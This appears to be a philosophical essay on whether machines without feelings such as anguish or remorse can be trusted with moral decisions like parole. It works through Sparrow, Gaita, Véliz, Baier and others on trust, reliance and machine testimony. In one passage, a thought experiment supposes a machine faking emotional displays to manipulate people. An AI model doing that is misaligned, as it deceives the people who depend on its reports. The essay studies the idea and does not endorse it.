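# Trusting machines to act morally when they lack human moral experience

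## Trust, moral agency and moral experience

Computer systems now make or shape many decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Algorithms select job candidates, help diagnose disease and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. People who make such decisions can agonise beforehand and feel guilty afterwards, and they have to live with the result. Machines apparently experience none of this. Whether that is a reason not to trust them with moral decisions is a question in moral philosophy, but the answer depends partly on how machines behave and how people respond to them.

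A hypothetical judge who decides which prisoners to release on parole loses sleep over the hard hearings, and when a man she released hurts someone, it troubles her for years. Real people do the job in a similar way. In Law360 Canada's *Emotionally laden deliberations as a parole board member*, a former member of a Canadian parole board recalls the hearing of a woman who had killed a very young child she was babysitting. The child's parents and grandparents attended, as did the woman's husband, sister and minister. The writer remembers the hearing as very emotional and the deliberation with colleagues as difficult.

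Suppose a machine that feels nothing does the judge's job. It releases more prisoners than she does, and fewer of them go on to commit crimes.

A machine could plausibly have a better record than human decision-makers. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, trained a statistical model on data from 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015. The model used 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and arrest history, to estimate his chance of a new arrest within three years. Laqueur and Copus estimated that if the board had released the lowest-risk prisoners first, it could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, or released the same number and roughly halved the arrest rate.

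The board may have noticed something about the men it refused that the records left out, so Laqueur and Copus checked the model against 6,784 prisoners who were denied parole and later left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violent crimes. The main estimates hold even if refused prisoners were twice as risky as the model predicted. But arrest is the only outcome in the study, and a parole board may also consider rehabilitation or what a crime deserves. Laqueur and Copus do not recommend letting their model decide. Other researchers have begun to try general-purpose chatbots on the same task. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases.

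### The basic terms

Whether it makes sense to trust the parole machine depends on how trust differs from reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, without assuming anything about its motives. Trust also assumes that the other party has good will or a commitment. This is why a person we trusted can betray us, while an alarm clock that fails to ring can only disappoint its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits this way of distinguishing them to the philosopher Annette Baier. It also separates trust, which is an attitude, from the trustworthiness of the person who receives it, since people can trust a swindler or distrust an honest judge.

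A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses roughly this definition and says that toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts on purpose, but it would be silly to blame it for theft.

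Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. In the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974, a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. Processing information is different from having felt experience, since a robot could detect that a stove is hot and pull its hand away without feeling pain.

Moral experience consists of the feelings involved in moral life. These include anguish (the distress of facing a grave choice for which nobody else can take responsibility), empathy with the people affected, and afterwards guilt or remorse (the pained recognition that one has wronged someone). In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a creature that has none of these feelings but behaves just as people do. It gives to charity, stands up for the vulnerable, and can also insult and betray people, but it feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it takes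 one.

Authenticity has two senses in this debate. The first is having the feelings one shows. A parole machine that said it was sorry in every refusal, without feeling sorry, would not be authentic in this sense. Sparrow (2021) is concerned with this sense in *Why machines cannot be moral*, which argues that nobody can credit a machine with remorse without some way to tell real remorse from a false show of it. The second sense is making and owning a choice as one's own. Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems fail here, because training imposes their values from outside and they cannot critically revise them. A person can be authentic in the first sense but not the second. Véliz describes someone who distrusts her deepest convictions and copies other people instead, and this person's feelings might all be genuine.

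Finally, a being has felt stakes when its actions can bring it loss or suffering that it would feel. The judge could lose sleep, her good name and her good opinion of herself. An official could switch the machine off after a disastrous release, but it is hard to see what the machine would have lost. Véliz similarly argues that locking up a robot would be only for show, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

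### An argument against trusting machines

With these terms in hand, the case against trusting the parole machine fits into four steps.

1. To trust an agent to act well is to expect it to act for moral reasons, even in cases nobody foresaw.
2. In humans, that disposition rests on moral experience.
3. Machines have no moral experience.
4. So people should not trust machines to act well.

Véliz illustrates the unforeseen cases in step 1 with a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer. Because a computer needs something it can detect, the programmer tells it not to make people frown or cry. This rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still following a stand-in for morality and will eventually meet a case that the stand-in does not fit.

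A similar problem could arise in parole decisions. Suppose a prisoner with a very low risk score begs to stay inside because men in his old neighbourhood have promised to kill him. A model trained only to predict arrests will rank him among the first to release. A judge, one hopes, would see at once that the prisoner's own safety matters too. A present-day chatbot given the same file would probably recognise this as well, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing rather than relying on a list of exceptions. The vaccination example therefore has less force against such systems than against the kind of algorithm Véliz describes, though they may not handle every stranger case.

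Some philosophers deny step 1. They hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. If that is right, the machine's record is an excellent reason to trust it, and the judge's sleepless nights matter only if they improve her own record.

Others do not dispute step 1 and propose that people rely on machines rather than trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, would drop the word "moral" and ask engineers for safe machines, which people can use in restricted settings. Their example of a harmlessly unpredictable machine is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Nobody can predict its next move, but the worst it can do is lose. Parole is not restricted in that way, because any fact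 about a prisoner's life might be relevant to the decision. A person who merely relies on the parole machine therefore still has to worry about cases nobody foresaw.

Step 2 is about human beings, but the conclusion is about machines. The argument therefore also needs the premise that only moral experience could support the disposition to act for moral reasons. Véliz accepts this premise, arguing that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Semler rejects it, arguing that feelings may be how humans usually notice moral reasons and act on them, but a different kind of being might do so without feelings. Semler admits that this is partly speculation, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

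The admission still allows a more modest version of the argument. If feeling is part of what makes people act for moral reasons, then a machine without feeling lacks one of the usual grounds for expecting good conduct, and anyone who wants others to trust it should supply a different one. This would justify withholding trust for now but not permanently, because enough good conduct in sufficiently strange cases might provide that ground.

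Another objection to step 2 is that feelings often make people behave worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Semler discusses, suggests that armed robots might act more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not cloud their decisions. Bad moods can similarly affect a parole judge's decisions.

Step 3 is disputed. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), while Sandle's *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (2026) reports that Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots. In an interview for Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that consciousness requires a nervous system with large-scale rhythmic activity, and that AI agents can do extraordinary things without the beginnings of an inner life.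 Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* contrasts the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness is unlikely to emerge from computation, with the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees a small chance that current systems already have it. NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?* presents Stephen Law's argument that if tiny devices took over the work of a person's neurons one at a time, the person would never notice consciousness fading, so the resulting artificial brain should be conscious. Even if this argument works, it concerns machines that copy a brain, which chatbots do not do. Chatbots' reports of feelings are weak evidence of consciousness, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says he does not know whether AI models are conscious.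 Showing that a machine is conscious would not be enough to refute step 3, since it might have some faint experience without guilt or empathy. The debate over trust is therefore best read as a debate about what follows if machines feel nothing.

### Three questions to keep apart

Writers on this subject often fail to separate three questions: whether a machine can be a moral agent, whether it will behave well, and whether people are willing to trust it. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, criticizes the failure to separate the first two. Graff finds it unclear whether critics of moral machines, such as Sparrow and Véliz, deny only that a machine could be a full moral agent or also deny that it could be "functionally moral", which means roughly that it reliably does the right thing whatever goes on inside it.

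Sparrow grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect, but denies that this would make the machine ethical. Véliz denies that algorithms are moral agents and also doubts that they will ever match human moral judgment. Only this doubt gives a direct reason to expect bad decisions from the parole machine.

Moral agency and good behavior can occur without each other. A corrupt parole judge is a moral agent who behaves badly. Formosa and colleagues describe a toaster with a light that warns people when it is too hot to touch. The toaster protects their fingers without deliberating.

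Moral agency does affect who has to answer for a bad decision. According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most writers on AI ethics take it as an article of faith that machines cannot be moral agents, and so they trace responsibility back to human beings. On this view, if a machine releases a prisoner who then kills someone, the people who designed or deployed the machine must answer for the death. How likely the prisoner was to kill is a separate question that must be answered with evidence.

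Willingness to trust is a separate matter, since people might trust a parole machine with a poor record because it has a kind voice, or refuse one with an excellent record because it seems cold. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish what the public accepts from what is acceptable, and give the example of smartphone users who put up with software that tracks their movements. They also ask developers who want the public's trust to specify what people should trust. If it is the algorithm, outsiders need to be able to inspect how it works. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates. A victim's family at a parole hearing could fairly ask officials which of these they are being asked to trust.

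## The case that a machine cannot face a moral decision as its own

Officials answering the victim's family might point to the algorithm, its designers or its testing, but none of these is a person who looked at the prisoner's case and decided to release him. Some philosophers think this is the main problem with the idea of a moral machine. In their view, a machine can answer a moral question but never faces it as its own decision to make.

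### Sartre on anguish

*Existentialism is a Humanism*, a lecture by Sartre (1946), gives a well-known account of what it is to face a decision. Sartre defends the view that nothing fixes a person's nature or purpose in advance. He contrasts people with a paper-knife, whose purpose comes before its existence because a craftsman knows what it is for before he makes it. A person exists first and acquires a character by choosing. Sartre was an atheist, and he thought that without God there is no list of values for people to consult either.

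A person who fully realizes this feels anguish. Someone who chooses a course of action also affirms that it is good, and so sets an example for everybody without any proof of being entitled to do so. Sartre describes a military leader who orders an attack and sends ten, fourteen or twenty men to their deaths. His orders from above are general, so he has to interpret them, and the men's lives depend on his interpretation.

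Sartre calls the commander's anguish "a condition of action itself", not an obstacle to it. To act is to choose one of several possibilities, and the commander is in anguish because he sees that he could choose another and that only his choice settles the matter. On this account, a commander who felt no anguish would no longer see that he was choosing. Sartre says that people who show no anguish are hiding it or running away from it. This makes the theory hard to test, because a calm commander could not count as evidence against it.

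A person who asks for advice still has to make the decision himself. During the Second World War, one of Sartre's pupils had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who had lost her elder son and lived only for her surviving one. Christian teaching about loving one's neighbour did not settle which neighbour came first, and Kant's rule against treating people as means counted against both options. The pupil decided to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre objected that he could find out how much he loved his mother only by staying with her. Asking a priest would not have spared him the choice either, because some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so by choosing a priest he would already have chosen the advice.

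A parole machine resembles Sartre's paper-knife because its makers decide what it is for before it exists. It compares outcomes and selects one, apparently with no sense that the matter is open, so in Sartre's terms it does not choose. But this is no reason to expect worse selections from it. Sartre does not claim that anguish helps a military commander plan a better attack, and he denies that anyone can use feelings as a guide to action.

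### Adam, Brian and Charles

Sparrow also thinks that nobody can hand a moral decision to someone else. But unlike Sartre, he holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that a person cannot make an answer right by approving of it. His argument in *Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who once taught him, and starts from three invented cases.

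In the first case, Adam's father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he has often put his own family first. He has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. He installs a phone app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, and that can very accurately reproduce the advice of a panel of experts. He does what it recommends and sleeps easily.

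Brian needs to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage, but he struggles with compound interest. An accountant recommends an app, and Brian relies on its figures. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes will not start. A friend who loves cars recommends a garage, and Charles follows its engineer's advice without further thought.

Sparrow expects readers to find Adam foolish but to see nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do. If Brian's figures turn out to be wrong, he can console himself that he was not at fault. Adam can't console himself this way, because any remorse he later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's calculations.

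Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could do Brian's sums for him, because the same things matter to the calculation whoever does it, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. He means that Adam cannot pass the responsibility to someone else, and that Adam's character and history are part of what we assess when we assess his reasoning. He does not mean that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and both be right. If Adam keeps his father alive out of sentimentality, the sentimentality is itself a way of being wrong, on the view Sparrow takes from Gaita. Tiredness might cause Brian to make a mistake in his sums, but it would not be part of the mistake. Gaita holds that nearly all moral thinking is personal in something like this way.

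One objection is that Charles's decision is personal too, because a faulty car could kill someone. Sparrow replies that an engineer can tell Charles what is wrong with the brakes, but whether to put other people at risk by driving is a moral question that Charles must answer himself.

The reply is good, but Adam also differs from Brian and Charles in that he hardly thinks at all. If he had telephoned a wise aunt, done exactly what she told him and slept just as well, he would seem equally shallow. The contrast therefore supports the claim that people cannot hand over their moral decisions to anyone, human or machine. To show something peculiar to machines, Sparrow still needs to identify a difference between the app and the aunt.

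### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow thinks the difference lies in moral authority. He does not object to asking for advice, which can be a sign that someone is taking a decision seriously. Some advice is factual, as when Adam asks the doctors how well his father would recover, and some is theoretical, such as an explanation of how to weigh probable benefits against each other. Both kinds are worth the same whoever gives them. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from a person who has faced something similar, and its weight depends on the life that person has led.

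Gaita says that some people "stand behind" their words. The blog post *Gaita (5)* quotes his description of Socrates, who wanted people to speak "out of what they had made of themselves". If Adam's aunt once had to make the same decision about her husband, Adam has reason to listen when she tells him that he will be able to live with it. An app could display the same sentence without ever having faced such a decision. Sparrow says that some sentiments are profound when a morally exemplary person expresses them but banal when printed on a tea towel.

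Sparrow argues that machines have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake. They also lack the faces and voices by which people tell a serious adviser from a glib one. He concludes that machines are neither wise nor foolish, since nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and that an app can advise Adam only in the way a book can.

Much of Sparrow's argument depends on readers sharing his reactions. *Gaita (5)* complains that Gaita calls opposing positions "not serious" when he has run out of arguments against them. Sparrow's description of Adam as shallow is open to a similar complaint, because it gives readers who admire Adam's efficiency little reason to reconsider.

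In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2023) changes the story to try to produce the opposite reaction. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonizes about his father until he can get no further, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Nobody knows his father better than he does, and nobody knows Adam better than Hal, so he consults Hal, aware that he will still be responsible and will have to live with the result.

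This Adam seems blameless, probably because he no longer treats the machine as a way out of the decision. But as Gogoshin admits, Hal need not have values of its own and can only help Adam act on his. The case of Sartre's pupil suggests a further difficulty. If the strength of Adam's love for his father is not settled until he acts on it, there may be nothing yet for Hal to detect. Hal could still predict what Adam would do, but that would not answer his question about what he ought to do.

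Gogoshin also defends the tea towel as a source of moral guidance. A person might read a message on one, knowing nothing about who put it there, think it over and decide to live by it. That is surely possible, but Sparrow could accept it because the reader in this example supplies all the moral thought.

### Remorse and the machine's own decision

All of this concerns machines as advisers. A machine that decides on parole is in Adam's position, not the app's. Adam should not leave his decision to a machine, but that does not show that a machine could never face a moral decision as its own. Sparrow uses a separate argument about remorse to reach that conclusion.

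The argument relies on Gaita's account of remorse. The blog post *Evil* (2023), a commentary on Gaita's book *Good and Evil*, quotes what he takes to be the typical words of remorse: "My God what have I done. How could I have done it?" For Gaita, remorse is a pained and incredulous realization of what the deed means, not just an emotional reaction to a fact the wrongdoer already grasps. It is also about a particular victim, so a remorseful murderer is haunted by the individual he killed. The post distinguishes remorse from regret with the example of a divorce that was good for both partners. The blogger does not regret the divorce but feels remorse for the pain that led up to it.

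According to *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality*, Gaita holds that nobody can understand a situation as morally problematic unless it makes sense for the person who acted to feel genuine remorse.

Sparrow applies this to machines. A machine's decision could be a moral decision for it only if we could make sense of its feeling remorse afterwards. We would have to understand how guilt could blight its life, how forgiveness could transform that life, or how someone could pity the machine for having become a wrongdoer. Sparrow struggles to imagine any machine of which this would be true. He concludes that machines' decisions are not decisions for them, and he denies on similar grounds that anyone could punish them.

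The argument requires only that remorse would make sense, whether or not the person feels it. A judge who feels nothing after a release she ordered ends in disaster has still faced a moral decision, because remorse would have made sense. In the earlier paper *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow allows that a greater tragedy or a temporary psychological deficit might prevent someone from feeling remorse.

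Sparrow's argument distinguishes people from machines by whether remorse would make sense for them, not by whether they feel it. He can therefore agree with *Evil*, which objects to Gaita that remorse is "all too rare" and doubts that murderers and rapists are often haunted by their victims. But this distinction also makes his argument less useful to anyone who wants a reason to trust people over machines. If many people never feel remorse, the fact that it would make sense for them gives little assurance about how any of them will behave.

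### Faces and bodies

Sparrow's argument that remorse makes no sense in a machine draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected the idea that we work out from evidence that other people have minds. *Gaita On Recognizing The Human* discusses the passage in which Wittgenstein wrote, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," and denied that this was an opinion. People wince when somebody else bangs their head, and they look into a person's face while bandaging that person's wound. Sparrow thinks that words such as "pain" and "remorse" get their meaning from a shared life full of such responses.

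We can therefore apply these words only where we could tell a real case from a false one. Sparrow and his colleague Gene Flenady give the example of a wrongdoer who may feel remorse or only irritation at the consequences. We judge which it is from the person's face and tone of voice. They argue that the distinction between remorse and irritation has no content where nobody could make such judgments, even in principle.

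The fullest version of the argument is in *The Turing Triage Test*, where Sparrow imagines a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with many small lights on the front. The engineer who designed it explains which patterns of lights mean great pain, slight pain and happiness, and people adjust how they treat the machine. Then she comes back and says she was reading the wrong manual, and the patterns mean something else. Sparrow argues that no study of the machine's behavior or structure would show whether she has it right this time, or whether the machine is displaying emotions it does not feel in order to manipulate people.

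The engineer could at least learn which lights come on when something damages the machine and which come on when its work goes well. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behavior and other mental states, might regard that as enough. Sparrow does not, because he thinks it leaves open whether the machine feels anything. A sceptic could raise the same doubt about human beings. Sparrow replies that this doubt does not arise in ordinary life, and that anyone who seriously held it about people in general would be confused. His argument therefore depends on a difference in how we respond to people and to machines.

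Sparrow observes that people who call a laptop "sulking" put the word in inverted commas, and he takes this as a sign that they do not really believe it. But *Gaita On Recognizing The Human* quotes Gaita's observation that white racists put the inner lives of black and Asian people in inverted commas too, as if "we feel remorse and they feel 'remorse'". Those inner lives were entirely real. This does not make a laptop's moods real, but it does show that people can find it impossible to take genuine feelings seriously, so our responses to machines could be mistaken. Sparrow insists that his point is about concepts, not about what people happen to feel. Even so, he needs some way to tell whether the limit lies in the concept or in the people using it.

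It is also unclear how much faces matter to Sparrow. In 2004 he considered androids that looked exactly like people and had equally expressive faces. He thought the doubt would return even then, because someone had designed them. If so, the argument rests on machines being artefacts, and the filing cabinet's lack of a face doesn't matter. In 2021 he allowed that a machine might come to count as capable of remorse through its bodily expressions and its place in our daily lives, although he suspected that by then it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. On this later view, the argument applies to today's machines and to any that remain recognizably like them.

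Other philosophers reject any connection between remorse and decision. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that a robot does not need emotions, feelings or other human traits to be an agent. In its account, a robot becomes a candidate for agency when its behavior is too complex to explain mechanically, and people would then have to learn to read its motives as they read one another's. The disagreement with Sparrow is about what makes a decision one's own, and no experiment on a machine could resolve it.

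### A machine that acts

The argument about advice carries over in one way to machines that act. A parole board that installs a machine is in much the same position as Adam with his app. Its members cannot ease their consciences by saying that the machine made the decision. Sparrow himself concludes that designers and users are responsible even for what a machine does in situations they did not foresee, and he thinks that when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use one.

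Adam, however, knows his father, while the members of the board may never have heard of the prisoner their machine releases. They chose a policy, perhaps years earlier, and nobody has faced the question of what to do about this man. If Sparrow is right that moral decisions belong to particular people, then no one, including the machine, makes the decision that the judge once made.

The blog essay *The Conscience of a Machine* describes a similar loss in the case of driverless cars. In its example, a school bus carrying forty children crosses a car's path on a bridge, and the car must either swerve, which may kill its owner, or keep going. The author expects such machines to "lose no sleep over their decisions". The author argues that the weight of a moral choice lies partly in having to live with it afterwards, and that a machine cannot know what that is like.

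But if the car swerves, the children on the bus are safe whether or not swerving was the car's own decision. Sparrow's argument is therefore not a prediction of how a machine will behave.

Sparrow says that trying to teach an AI to be ethical from a body of ethical writing is "a non-starter", because the value of moral advice depends on the authority of the person giving it. His reasoning implies that such training cannot give a machine moral authority, but the training may still help produce a machine that treats people decently. Sparrow also remarks that there is little evidence that people who teach ethics behave better than anyone else. Skill with moral language is evidently a poor guide to how people behave, and it could be a poor guide to how machines behave as well.

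### Gogoshin on remorse

Gogoshin accepts that remorse is important in human morality and explains why. Imagining how guilty we would feel affects what we choose. When we act badly, we suffer remorse as a punishment, and it leads us to reform. We tend to trust other people's good will only when we see that they are capable of remorse. Remorse may depend on a capacity for empathy, which could be the source of both moral knowledge and moral motivation.

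But Gogoshin points out that this describes how morality might work in human beings. Like Semler, Gogoshin thinks a machine might notice what is morally significant, and be moved by it, in some other way.

Gogoshin adds that people usually do wrong because they are weak-willed, impulsive, selfish or inattentive, not because they don't know what is right. A machine that could give sound moral advice might therefore be more likely than a human to follow it. This claim needs evidence, since giving good advice and acting on it are different abilities in machines as well as in people.

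Another worry is that a machine never authors its own values. Gogoshin replies that human values also come at least partly from outside. Philosophers usually count values as a person's own if the person endorses them on reflection and acts on them. That standard would exclude the AI systems that Formosa and colleagues describe, which cannot critically revise what training has given them, but it would not exclude every possible machine.

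Gogoshin suggests that something other than remorse might serve the same function. But Sparrow claims that a machine cannot wrong anyone unless it is capable of remorse, so a machine with a perfect substitute for the effects of remorse would still fail his test. Someone who accepts Gaita's account of morality can therefore keep Sparrow's conclusion, but cannot infer from it that machines will be insensitive to moral considerations, because Sparrow has not shown that only remorse could produce that sensitivity. Gogoshin, however, has shown only that an alternative is conceivable, and calls the resulting optimism cautious.

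### The testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* extends the argument from what machines do to what they tell us. Sparrow and Flenady combine the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of language with one assumption, that machines cannot be morally responsible. Readers can grant this for any reason, so the argument does not depend on claims about faces and bodies.

According to Brandom, a speaker who asserts something is answerable for it, and takes on a commitment to defend it with reasons and act in ways that fit it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not really made the claim. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red has not made a claim either, because it works like a measuring instrument.

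Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like a parrot's squawks. If a machine cannot answer for its statements, they are not testimony and are not in themselves reasons to believe anything. We can use them as reasons when a person vouches for them. People seldom notice this because someone has usually vouched for a machine before they encounter it.

If a parole machine gives a prisoner a high risk score and the prisoner asks the board to justify it, a member who only cites the machine's output has offered an excuse. To justify the score, she must give her reasons for relying on the machine. For Sparrow and Flenady, it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable, even if the board member cannot explain how it works. But others can always reopen the question, just as later judges can overturn a precedent, so Sparrow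 and Flenady conclude that people can cover the gap without ever closing it.

They tie meaning to both action and responsibility. In a footnote they say that ChatGPT can report that a red thing is not green but cannot stop when a light turns red, which casts doubt on whether it has the concept of red. This will not hold for every machine, since a language model controlling a car could report that the light was red and also brake. The footnote adds that ChatGPT cannot be responsible for failing to stop, and on their view the same would be true of the car. Their argument therefore depends on responsibility, and giving machines more to do will not answer it.

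The claim that a machine's statements provide no reason for belief seems too strong, since a thermometer gives people good reasons for belief without being responsible for anything. Brandom himself allows that someone who hears the parrot can infer that something red is nearby. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that only cooperative speakers can assert something, but that other speakers can still transmit knowledge in a different way. Sparrow and Flenady can agree, provided that the person who draws the inference takes responsibility for it. Their gap then concerns who has to answer for wrong information more than whether machines can inform us.

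*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) replies that having someone to answer for a claim does not make the claim any better supported. If a prison director vouches for a prisoner's risk score, the prisoner has someone to blame, but he also needs grounds he can contest, such as the data behind the score.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) starts from the observation that people already adjust how far they believe an AI system according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's track record, as they do with a human informant. The paper argues that people who only pretend to treat the system's outputs as testimony should explain why they keep doing so, and that people who are not pretending should not dismiss out of hand what a machine reports about its inner states. Such reports may not be believable, but they deserve the same kind of evaluation as other testimony.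 By this argument, a machine's expression of remorse would deserve that evaluation too. But a track record helps only where someone can check the answers, and Sparrow's filing cabinet was meant to show that nobody can check reports of this kind.

Another difficulty is that the people who are supposed to vouch for a machine may be unable to take responsibility for what it says. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a household assistant that has spent a year adapting to its user. It suggests a lasagne for two to the user, a vegan who has invited five friends, then apologizes and promises to find a better recipe. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, and the company that sold the assistant has made this user no promise about recipes. Löhr argues that owners cannot stand in for the chatbot here, so either chatbots do not really speak or we should broaden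 our notion of responsibility to include them. Löhr prefers the second option. Sparrow already thinks that writers who hold machines responsible are using a weakened notion of responsibility, and would presumably say the same of this one.

Sparrow and Flenady later also argued, in the abstract of their talk *On not being a robot*, that something that cannot stand behind its own claims cannot assess ours or recognize us as rational agents. A prisoner who explains to a parole machine why he has changed might get an accurate estimate of his risk, but nobody would have accepted or rejected what he said.

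## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

A prisoner can rely on a machine that accurately estimates his risk. Several philosophers think he still can't trust it, because trust requires something that no machine has, however good its record. They disagree about what that is, and only some of them mention feeling.

### Baier on good will

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complains that moral philosophers had written very little about trust, although everyone depends on it. People notice trust mainly when it fails. Baier distinguishes it from reliance with the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. If they count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in profit to make him careful, they are only relying on people. They trust the shopkeeper if they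 also count on him to want them to come to no harm.

People can rely on someone's habits without relying on his good will. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trusting someone means giving them an opportunity to do harm and expecting them not to take it. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

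Trust usually also involves discretion. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter expect him to decide how to look after the child and to recognize where his job ends. If he paints the nursery purple, he has gone beyond what they entrusted to him, even if he meant well.

A parole judge has discretion over things other people care about, the prisoner's freedom and the public's safety. The prisoner and the public trust her, in Baier's sense, if they count on her not to be indifferent to them. A machine could perhaps exercise such discretion, since a chatbot can often tell from context what a task includes. Whether a machine could have good will is harder to assess. If good will means caring how people fare, and caring is partly a feeling, a machine that feels nothing has none. If it means only a settled tendency to give weight to people's interests, such a machine might have it. Baier admits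 that "good will" is vague, and her definition is compatible with both readings.

### Jones on being moved

Karen Jones (1996) keeps good will as part of trust and treats trust as an emotional attitude. The person who trusts feels confident of the other's good will and competence, and expects the other to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on them" (quoted in Ryan 2020, *In AI We Trust*). This confidence affects how people interpret events. Someone whose trusted friend is late will probably blame the traffic before suspecting contempt. Jones warns that people who trust can be fooled because they interpret events selectively (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

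In this account, the person who trusts is the one who feels the emotion. The trusted party must be moved by the other's dependence, and it is less clear that this requires feeling. Jones herself ruled out machines. In a passage that Nickel (2011) quotes in *Trust in Technological Systems*, she says she can rely on her old car to get her from A to B, but that "one can only trust things that have wills". However, having a will is not obviously the same as having feelings.

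Jones's later work widens the gap. Nguyen reports in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that Jones came to describe a trustworthy person as someone who takes the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. This description does not mention feeling. Suppose a chatbot learns that a prisoner turned down a place on a training course because the board promised him a hearing that week, and it recommends keeping the hearing date for that reason. It has at least behaved as Jones's trustworthy person would. Whether it has treated his dependence as a reason, or only produced the right output, depends on whether a being without feelings can respond to moral reasons.

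Jones's account also fits the judge awkwardly. The prisoner may be counting on her to release him, while the victim's family is counting on her to refuse. She would be a bad judge if she let these hopes sway her. She can honour the trust of both only if both are counting on her to decide fairly.

### Hawley on commitment

Nguyen reports Onora O'Neill's objection to Baier that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any good will. The same seems true of a judge. Katherine Hawley concluded that motives do not separate trust from reliance. On her account, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but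 could not complain of betrayal if there were none one day, because nobody had committed to providing them.

This fits the parole judge well. By taking the job, she commits to considering each case on the evidence. She betrays a prisoner if she never opens his file, even if she wishes him well, but she can dislike him and still keep her commitment by reading every page and deciding fairly.

Hawley's account requires the trusted party to be able to make commitments, but not to feel anything, and a chatbot can produce the words of a promise. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that nobody makes a commitment without being answerable for it, and that machines are not answerable for anything. This argument about responsibility excludes machines for their lack of feeling only if responsibility depends on feeling, or at least, as Sparrow holds, on a capacity for remorse. Someone who rejects that connection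 could accept Hawley's account and still think that an unfeeling machine might one day deserve trust.

Nguyen also credits Hawley with observing that people either rely on something or don't, but can trust a person, distrust them, or do neither. If a machine cannot make commitments, it seems right neither to trust nor to distrust it. A prisoner who accepts that nobody can trust the parole machine therefore need not distrust it, just as he doesn't distrust a thermometer.

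### Ryan's argument

Ryan uses these accounts to criticize the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines call for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the designers, the organizations that use AI and the technology itself. Ryan objects to including the technology. The phrase is now common, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, write that people increasingly regard trustworthy AI as essential in sensitive fields, including criminal justice.

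Ryan argues that someone who trusts another party to do something is confident that the other party will do it, believes they are competent, and is vulnerable if things go wrong. All of this can be true when a person relies on an AI system. But someone who trusts may also feel betrayed, and expects the other party to act from good will or from a commitment to the relationship. Ryan thinks AI does not meet these further conditions.

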